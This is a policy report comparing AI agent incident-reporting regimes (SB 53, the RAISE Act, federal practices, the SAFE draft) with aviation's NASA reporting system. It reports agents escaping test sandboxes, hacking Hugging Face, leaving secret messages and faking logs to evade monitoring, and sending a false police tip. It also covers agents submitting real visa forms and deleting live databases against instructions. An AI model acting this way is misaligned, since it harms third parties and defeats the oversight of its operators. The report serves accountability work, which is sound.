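The deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October. If this had been a critical safety incident, the 15 days would have started in September rather than July.

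The report needs only four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies
- a short and plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A developer explaining why an incident qualifies might write that the damage exceeded $1 billion, but it doesn't have to give the amount, name the victims or analyse the cause. It may amend the report if it learns more, but isn't required to. Without the regular updates that the EU's Code of Practice calls for, California could be left with a first estimate that soon goes out of date, as the one at PocketOS did.

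Members of the public can use the same channel, so the victim of an agent failure wouldn't have to rely on the developer to report it. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The channel also covers only critical safety incidents, which excludes nearly everything a small business is likely to experience.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them by request. The office and the state's attorney general may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an anonymised, combined summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. The reporting law covers so few developers that readers could easily guess which company was behind a single incident, so the office may have to keep its summary vague.

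A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. "Large" means more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

### Which developers and models the law covers

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, later stages of training that adjust how a model behaves. The threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk.

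A company with even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but it only has to report incidents that involve its frontier models. The law encourages but does not require reports about its smaller models, even if one of them causes a death. So if two of the company's agents did the same damage, one running on a frontier model and the other on a smaller model, the company would only have to report the first incident.

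By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify which models qualify. It doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

Companies that only use agents have no duty under SB 53. In the PocketOS case, the law wouldn't apply to PocketOS or its host, Railway, and would apply to Cursor's maker only if that company had trained its own frontier model. Anthropic might have a duty for its model, but it was the company furthest from the loss.

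### Why the Hugging Face intrusion didn't qualify

At a state hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the intrusion by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The intrusion clearly falls outside three of the law's four kinds of incident, because it caused no known death or injury and no known account puts the damage near $1 billion.

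The remaining kind, in which a model deceives its developer, is less clear-cut. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published in July, reported that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. METR's investigators later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deception to get around monitoring. METR published its report on 26 August, 16 days after Snow spoke.

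The case for a report would then depend on whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". An unsupervised cyberattack by about 700 agents is one of the listed kinds of conduct, and it is easy to imagine a more damaging target than Hugging Face. But the office could reasonably reply that the attack fell far short of killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. The law has no test for how much the risk must rise, so Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the wording doesn't clearly settle the question.

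The developer decides whether an incident qualifies before the office does, and the office may never hear about incidents that the developer decides don't qualify. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the intrusion.

Companies disclosed other agent incidents late, and chose when and how to do so. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

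OpenAI asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53, the state's AI law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. It would define such incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

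California doesn't seem to have made the change. The legislative session was nearly over when OpenAI asked, and Fischer and Presta still called the definition narrow at the end of November. OpenAI's wording would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would add little data on costs. A coding agent that deletes its own user's database or an agent that pays the wrong supplier hasn't compromised another organisation's secrets.

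### New York: a shorter deadline for the same report

New York's RAISE Act will give frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's Department of Financial Services (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

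According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, New York's report has the same four items as California's, and members of the public can also file one. New York will learn of an incident up to 12 days sooner than California, but probably in less detail, because the developer will have had less time to investigate. As in California, the attorney general enforces the law, and victims can't sue under it.

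New York has one advantage because a new office in the department can make its own rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), though the office doesn't appear to have issued any on incident reports yet. The department also supervises insurance companies, which would be among the main users of data on agent losses, so it has an unusually good reason to ask how much was lost. Large developers will help pay to run the law's disclosure system.

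In October, the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University responded to the RAISE Act with a memo, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). The memo argues that no threshold based on computing power can account for agents, and proposes judging risk by how autonomous a system is, where it works and which tools it has. According to the memo, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, many of them meant for finance and business operations.

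These criteria are much better than a count of training operations for collecting data on losses, because a modest model with authority to pay invoices can lose more money than a frontier model that only summarises documents. But a customer can give an agent a new tool in an afternoon, so a company might come under the law without noticing. A rule that covered agents with permission to pay money or delete data would be easier to follow than one based on a general score for autonomy.

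Matias and Zhang also want reports from companies throughout the chain of deployment, because developers of models anyone can download often can't observe incidents. This would also bring in reports from the companies that know what a failure cost. Matias and Zhang add that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they propose infrastructure to make reporting cheaper.

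They also warn that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent it. That is another reason for incident reports to rely on logs rather than an agent's own account.

### Federal demands without penalties

Federal officials began demanding incident reports in October 2026, but they announced no penalty for companies that don't comply. A month earlier, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the administration's plan for overseeing advanced models included no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release.

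On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. Hoefer says the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form online. The department processed none of the applications.

The White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, responded the next day by telling AI companies that they must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the story for Axios in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force's statement specified no means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

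The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

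The day after the meeting, the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The action doesn't have to harm anyone outside the company. If an attacker directed the agent, for instance through prompt injection, the agencies don't treat that action as the main cause of a control incident.

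This definition would fit the published agent failures much better than SB 53's does. Replit's agent broke an explicit instruction by changing a live database during a code freeze. The PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume, which was surely outside the scope of its task. The agencies also give unauthorised financial transactions as an example, so some wrong payments would count. The DataTalks.Club deletion is harder to classify, because the agent was removing duplicates for its user when it destroyed the live platform.

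Under the practices, companies should coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The practices also define near misses and provide channels for reporting them to the three agencies. But they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and only "may also apply" to deployers. They are also voluntary, although they contain the best of these American definitions for collecting data on deployed agents.

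California could give federal guidance some legal force. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules if the document's reporting standards are about as strict or stricter. A developer that chose the alternative would break state law if it failed to meet the federal standard. The October practices might not qualify, because they largely leave out attacks by outsiders, while SB 53 covers deaths that result from stolen model weights. Developers would also have little reason to choose a broader duty than the one they already have.

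Federal work has continued since then but has not produced a binding duty to report. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed information sharing and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the task force met again on 12 November and that Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The group also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

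In December, six companies agreed to deadlines for hiring auditors, setting internal controls and holding board reviews. The commitments are voluntary, and those listed by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* do not include a duty to report incidents.

### GovAI's proposals and the state's reply

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, published a brief by Zaheed Kara in September 2026 on what the state and EU rules had missed. It makes seven recommendations:

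1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by testing safe harbours.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

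The Hugging Face case supports several of these proposals. Better attribution would have saved Hugging Face some work. METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's permission to investigate, and Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been. An investigator with legal authority wouldn't need to accept such a condition.

In response to critics, a spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. The number of reports is a reasonable concern, as it is with Article 73. By late September, AI companies were investigating "tens of thousands" of security incidents, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026).

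But GovAI doesn't propose reporting every cybersecurity incident, and the Hugging Face intrusion was far from routine. California could require developers to report successful break-ins by their own agents, but not every failed attempt. GovAI's call for near-miss reports would need a similar limit, since one evaluation can involve thousands of runs in which an agent tries something it shouldn't.

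None of the seven recommendations covers the amount lost or the number of agent runs. They would produce better explanations of serious failures at frontier developers, but not an estimate of what agents cost everybody else. In California, the office could probably add a question about losses without new legislation, because the law requires a reporting channel that "includes all of the following" four items, which reads like a minimum. Large developers already send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The Legislature could require them to send totals for agent runs on the same schedule.

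### SB 53 on the six tests

| Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Poor | The developer may have to explain why damage passed $1 billion, but never has to give an amount |
| Bearer | None | The report doesn't have to identify who was harmed or who paid |
| Cause | Poor | A short description is enough, and the developer doesn't have to analyse the cause |
| Exposure | None | The report has no measure of use |
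| Coverage | Poor | The rules are public, but they leave out deployers, smaller models and nearly all financial losses |
| Access | Partial | The public gets a yearly summary but can't obtain the reports |

The first yearly summary may well contain no incidents. If so, readers couldn't tell whether nothing serious had happened, developers had decided their incidents didn't qualify, or somebody had failed to report. The office could help readers interpret an empty summary by publishing how many reports it received and how many it judged to be below the threshold. It would have to volunteer those figures, because the law requires only a summary of critical safety incidents.

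## Would confidential near-miss reporting on the aviation model work for agents?

Confidential reporting would probably help people learn why agents fail and spot new hazards early. It would not show what the failures cost or how often they happen, and companies would need stronger incentives to take part than anyone has offered. The usual model is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which mostly collects mistakes that hurt nobody, whereas legal duties such as those in SB 53 and Article 73 concern serious harm.

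### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

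The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so they had good reason not to report their mistakes to it. The agency recognised that its enforcement role would "discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", as quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, so it asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA began in April 1976, with FAA funding. The analysts are pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

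### From report to alert

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, including flight attendants and mechanics. The form has a space for an account of the event and a strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens after a report is filed.

1. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Department of Justice and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the accident investigators and the FAA. In both cases the names stay on.
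2. The analysts combine reports about the same event and pick out the ones that deserve a full analysis. They may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved, returns the strip to the reporter as a receipt, and destroys the original report.
4. The anonymous version goes into a database that anyone can search.

Fewer than 20% of reports reach the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA keeps a broad category for each of the others.

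When a report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart or a faulty navigation aid, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. NASA can't order a repair, but an alert is often enough. After an alert about taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days, and its total had passed 2.3 million by 2026.

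### What the immunity covers

The FAA may not use an ASRS report as evidence against anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. But it may learn of the same mistake from another source, such as a controller. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) hold:

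- The pilot broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

NASA returns the identification strip to the pilot and keeps no copy, so only the pilot can prove who wrote the report. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

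ASRS excludes accidents, which are the most costly events. This suits its purpose because the FAA and accident investigators already learn of accidents in other ways. A reporting system for agents with the same exclusion would miss almost everything an insurer wants to price.

### Many reports, no rates

The number of reports about a problem does not show how common the problem is, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows how many people stay silent. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistical claims based only on the number of reports. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* adds that NASA does not verify the reports.

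Changes in the yearly number of reports don't reliably measure changes in risk. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet. Without the number of flights, that drop doesn't show whether flying became safer. The New York Times found that near misses in the database had more than doubled in a decade, but could not tell whether safety had worsened or people were reporting more, according to a passage quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls*.

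In a separate survey, NASA asked pilots directly how many events of each type they had experienced, so that it could calculate rates. *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (National Academies, 2009) examines this survey. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that a review found nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends.

Flight data monitoring is a better source of rates because it doesn't depend on what pilots choose to report. Software checks the recordings from an airline's flights for set events, such as an approach that is too fast. It checks the uneventful flights too, so the airline has a denominator. In a hypothetical case, 30 fast approaches in 10,000 flights would be a rate of 3 per 1,000.

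A recording shows that the aircraft was too fast, but someone has to ask the crew to find out that the captain was tired or had misheard an instruction. Many monitoring programmes therefore encourage crews to write a report for the airline after an automatic alert, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. This arrangement would suit agents, because software can count their runs and flag unusual ones, and an engineer can then explain a few of those.

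### Proposals to copy it for AI

In 2023, Shrishak proposed a voluntary reporting system for AI modelled on the FAA's. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a reporting hub. Dixon and Frase argued for a hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting in a 2024 paper for CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the harm framework described earlier. Wei and Heim describe their proposal as a federated design, in which government, industry and non-profit organisations would all use one reporting standard.

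CSET's hybrid is closest to what aviation does, because ASRS was designed to work alongside other reporting systems. Airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA, which also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability. Aviation handles this conflict by sending near-miss reports to people who can't punish anyone and accident reports, with names attached, to investigators.

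Compulsory reporting can also reduce harm. Kesari found, in a study cited by Wei and Heim, that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because firms became more careful. A voluntary system for agents would not justify dropping the existing legal duties, even though they are narrow.

### SAFE, the industry's draft

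The most developed proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), published as a draft on 4 August 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and others wrote it for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. SAFE would take reports from contributors including AI developers, companies that deploy agents, cloud providers and independent researchers.

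According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. An agent's belief that it was in a simulation would not excuse a member from reporting. This rule is clearly a response to the summer's escapes from test environments.

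Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days, where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90. The AI company TinyFish counts nine kinds of evidence that members would preserve, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and human approvals.

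Wei and Heim's framework has seven dimensions for describing any reporting system, and they show how far SAFE departs from its model.

| Dimension | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal (learning or accountability) | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Individuals, to NASA | Mostly organisations, to the exchange itself |
| Type of incident (safety, security or rights) | Safety | Mainly security |
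| How far the risk has developed (hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm) | Everything short of an accident | Harm and certain near misses |
| Enforcement (voluntary or compulsory) | Voluntary, with limited immunity as an incentive | Members join voluntarily, then agree to report |
| Anonymity (open, confidential or anonymous) | Confidential, then stripped of names | Confidential, with removal of names as a principle |
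| Action after a report | Alerts, a public database, a newsletter and studies | Analysis, shared security advice and some public reports |

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as an example of a system for analysing flight accidents, although NASA passes accident reports on to other agencies. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA executive, told Axios that the harness, the software around a model that lets it act, is the agent's flight recorder. ASRS, however, depends on people's own accounts rather than the flight recorders that investigators use after accidents.

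Confidentiality would be harder to protect under SAFE than under NASA's system, because SAFE would require members to keep detailed evidence, whereas NASA destroys the original report. Prompts and tool calls are also much harder to anonymize than a pilot's account, because they may reveal the product, the customer and the task. SAFE combines near-miss reporting with accident investigation, and the investigation part needs more legal protection than the draft offers.

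SAFE offers companies very little legal protection. Axios reports that it has no formal safe harbour and that the alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing threat information. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A company could therefore preserve its logs to help the industry and then have to hand them to a customer's lawyer.

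Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, argues that SAFE can work only as a system for learning. In Mitiga's *SAFE Explained*, Parnes complains that disclosure rules, such as the four-day deadline set by the SEC, the US financial regulator, encourage companies to share as little as possible. But SAFE also has a four-day deadline, and a public report after 30 days. Companies will probably show those reports to lawyers before sending them.

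SAFE was still a draft in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as the current request for comments. The alliance doesn't appear to have opened the exchange since. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members. The intrusion at Hugging Face would fit the draft's definition, but the company whose agents carried it out would have had no duty to report it.

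The deletions at Replit and DataTalks.Club would probably not count as harmful incidents, because the agents damaged systems they had permission to use. Brandon James Allen of Mitiga wants SAFE to cover more than harm to third parties, because most AI activity takes place inside a company's own systems. Broadening its scope this way would improve data on losses more than any change to the deadlines.

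### A pilot's objection, and a reader's

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, accepts the comparison between SAFE and ASRS but finds that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. He once clipped the corner of a block of controlled airspace after another radio call drowned out part of the controller's instruction, and he heard an order to remain clear as clearance to enter. He reported the mistake to NASA, which had no interest in blaming him. Under SAFE, governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers", and the draft doesn't mention any international public body.

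Accascina also worries that companies will treat embarrassment as a reason for secrecy. He would keep reports confidential and make the lessons public, with narrow exceptions that expire and can be reviewed. ASRS already does this, and it would be little burden on SAFE's members. Developers outside the alliance run agents too, and without the published lessons they would repeat mistakes that the members already understand.

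A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that pilots file reports because they get limited immunity, which lawmakers would find it difficult to offer AI companies after a summer of escapes. Flores added that controllers can see an aircraft stray without a report from the pilot, whereas the public learned of most AI incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them. Accascina called this a very good point, and answered that SAFE would at least offer "a common system of record, rather than no system at all".

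Flores is right about the incentive. Immunity is worth little to a company that doesn't expect to be caught, as some invented figures show. A pilot who expects a 20% chance that the FAA will notice a mistake, and who would lose $10,000 in a suspension, gains $2,000 on average by filing a report. A company that expects a 1% chance of discovery and a $1 million penalty gains $10,000 on average, which may not cover the legal review of its report. Better outside monitoring would therefore make voluntary reporting more attractive, as well as catching some incidents directly.

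### Safe harbours for companies, employees and researchers

No AI regulator yet offers anything like the FAA's waiver. GovAI has suggested testing safe harbours, and the White House task force has discussed protection for firms that report attacks. But even with a regulator's promise of leniency, an AI company would still fear that customers might sue or leave and that competitors might learn how its product works.

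A promise to keep the reports out of court might matter more. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from use in lawsuits. But a person who lost money may need the evidence. A reasonable compromise would protect the report but leave the company's original logs available to a court. Similarly, the FAA can't use what a pilot told NASA but can act on what it learns elsewhere.

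Outside researchers need another kind of protection, because AI companies' terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection, which can deter people from looking for faults. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes that companies offer safe harbour to researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules. Outsiders found the agents' messages on the German wiki, so they are a useful source of reports that don't depend on a company's willingness to report its own failures.

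### Companies are not pilots

Pilots who file reports are protecting their own licences and describing events they saw. Knowledge of an agent's near miss is usually held inside a company, where a manager decides whether to share it. The company has no licence to lose, and its report may help a competitor.

Railways are a discouraging precedent, even though railway workers resemble pilots more than AI companies do. NASA runs a close-call system for these workers with nearly the same design as ASRS, its aviation system, but it has not produced the same result. NASA's anniversary newsletter mentions the railway system among the successes, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part, according to a 2022 government report cited by Wei and Heim, and some withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Those 23 companies may have employed more than 3% of the industry's workers.

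Wei and Heim give further reasons why the aviation model may not suit AI. Developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details. Harm may occur in a hospital, a bank or a shop, so a reporting system would need many more participants than aviation has. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with trade unions, which barely exist at AI companies. The close cooperation that helps the FAA could also give AI developers too much influence over their regulator.

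Engineers and office workers could report directly instead of through their companies, as pilots do. But they would mostly fear their employer, and no regulator can overrule a dismissal or excuse a breach of a confidentiality agreement. A law would have to protect them, and the body receiving the reports would have to hide the employer's identity as well as the employee's. Hiding the employer is difficult when only a handful of companies train frontier models, but it should be much easier for the thousands of businesses that use agents for coding or invoices, where most of the losses in the published cases occurred.

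### Too many near misses to write up

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare happen up to 300 times as often as harm. At that ratio, the 41 losses in the first section's invented month would come with 12,300 near misses, more than the number of reports ASRS receives in most months from all of American aviation. Two million runs is also a small number, since Uber's monitoring tool alone covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

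Agents would produce too many near misses for people to write up by hand. Software could count them instead, and engineers could explain a random sample along with anything new or alarming. NASA's analysts already do something similar when they choose which aviation reports to analyse in full.

A reporting system for software agents would first need to define a near miss, which is hard. If an agent asks for permission to delete a live database and the user refuses, the approval step has worked as intended, but a tired user might have clicked yes. Counting such requests as near misses would make a company look more dangerous when it adds approval steps, because it would now see requests that used to go straight through. A better rule might count only events where the last safeguard worked by luck, such as when deleted data is recovered from a backup that the owner didn't know about.

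### What near misses can add to a cost estimate

Near-miss reports are good evidence about causes. After an accident, the people involved may be dead or afraid to admit an error, so investigators often have to reason backwards from incomplete facts. After a near miss, the people involved are alive and have less to lose, as NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* argues. An agent's logs can survive any failure, so investigators don't have to lose evidence the way they do when a pilot dies, but an engineer who gave an agent too many permissions has the same reasons as a pilot to keep quiet about the mistake.

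Near-miss reports can also warn of a hazard before it causes a loss. The crew that missed the mountain in October 1974 had encountered the same hazard that killed the passengers of Flight 514 in December. Likewise, before April 2026 it would have been useful to have a report of a coding agent that found a powerful token in an unrelated file and nearly used it. Researchers could use such a report to recreate the hazard offline, as Wang and colleagues did with published failures, and measure how often it causes current models to fail.

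The number of near misses is a poor basis for estimating the number of losses, because the ratio between them is far too uncertain. Besides the estimate of 300 to one, Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and 18% caused minor or temporary harm, a ratio of less than five to one. With 12,300 near misses, the first ratio gives 41 harmful events and the second about 2,700. Neither number would show how much money was lost in each event.

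| Test | ASRS model, applied to agents | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | None: near misses cause no loss, and accidents go elsewhere | Poor: covers some harmful events, but the evidence is mostly about what the agent did |
| Bearer | None | Partial: members must identify and notify affected organisations |
| Cause | Good: detailed accounts and follow-up questions, though nobody verifies them | Good on paper: accounts backed by preserved evidence |
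| Exposure | None | None |
| Coverage | Poor: unknown reporting fraction | Poor: members only, and mainly harm to third parties |
| Access | Good: anyone can search the anonymous reports | Undecided: some public reports, with exceptions for security and legal reasons |

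## Who can see an agent's failure, and what records must be kept?

Usually no single company can see both why an agent failed and what the failure cost. The companies closest to the model hold the technical logs, while the businesses and people downstream hold the invoices and lose the working hours. A complete record has to combine information from at least two of them, and it has to be assembled quickly because some logs are kept for only a month.

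### One wrong order, five parties

In a hypothetical case, a reseller of office equipment uses an agent to buy what its customers order. A school wants 100 desk lamps at €20 each. The agent enters 100 in the quantity box of the manufacturer's web shop, but the manufacturer sells these lamps in packs of ten, so 1,000 lamps arrive at the school. The web page gave the pack size, but the software around the model had cut that line to shorten the page before passing it to the model.

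| Party | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The shortened page, and the model's instruction to order 100 | The missing line, the delivery and the loss |
| Seller of the agent | The full page, the cut and every step the agent took | What it cost to put things right |
| Reseller (the deployer) | Its own request for 100, the invoice and the refund | Why 100 became 1,000 |
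| Manufacturer's web shop | A valid order for 100 packs from a known account | That an agent placed it, and that nobody wanted 1,000 lamps |
| School | 1,000 lamps in the hall | Almost everything else |

The manufacturer takes back 900 lamps for a 15% fee of €2,700. The reseller also pays €600 for freight and €300 for ten hours of staff time, and the school's caretaker loses four hours, worth €100. The total is €3,700, about a fifth of the €18,000 price of the surplus lamps.

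If only one of these parties had to report, the record would be half complete at best. SB 53 and Article 55 bind the model maker, whose transcript looks normal. The agent's seller could explain the error exactly but might put the loss at €18,000 or at nothing. The reseller could report its €3,600 but would have to guess at the cause, and the school might reasonably blame the manufacturer. If the manufacturer also reported its handling costs, they would overlap with the €2,700 fee.

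Aviation offers some evidence that asking a second party is worthwhile. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere.

### Failures that people notice first

A company can have a failure recorded in its logs and not know about it until somebody complains. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, mostly engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors caught the rest. In an equally large sample from Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%.

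Some of that gap is probably temporary, because nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from ones built for other kinds of service. The monitors also gave more false alarms, at 11.0% compared with 3.8% for other services.

These were failures of cloud services, though, not agents. About half of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied closely involved degraded performance, and only 14.5% involved bad output or a faulty content filter. A monitor that checks speed and error codes would count the lamp order as a success, since every request got a valid answer. The share of agent failures that people notice first could well be higher than 38.3%. That figure also excludes incidents that nobody noticed, and the paper omits the actual counts because of Microsoft's policy, so readers can't calculate a rate.

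### What an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues base their approach on the study of human error, which traces an accident through a chain of causes, from company practices down to one person's slip. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

- System factors are choices in training and design that stay the same wherever the agent runs. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause it.
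- Contextual factors are the task, tools and information in a particular use. A customer support agent might give generic advice because a limit on requests stops it from looking up the customer's order history.
- Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act. A coding agent that adds payments to a website might misunderstand what a subscription is and leave out the repeat billing. The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume that agents think like people.

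A system factor caused the order for 1,000 lamps, because the agent's software cut the line about packs from the page before the model received it. The same order could have resulted from a cognitive error if the model had received the line and disregarded it. If the web shop had kept timing out and the agent had placed ten orders of 100, the cause would have been largely contextual. The remedies differ by cause, because a better model still wouldn't receive a line that the software had cut.

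To tell such causes apart, Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the agent's tools. They want the incident report to include redacted logs, the exact version of the model and system, and basic facts about each tool, such as the actions it allows. Companies would keep more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it, including the full inputs and outputs of every component, a log of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the failure, such as the contents of the shopping cart for a purchase. In severe cases, investigators may also need access to the same version of the system to rerun the task.

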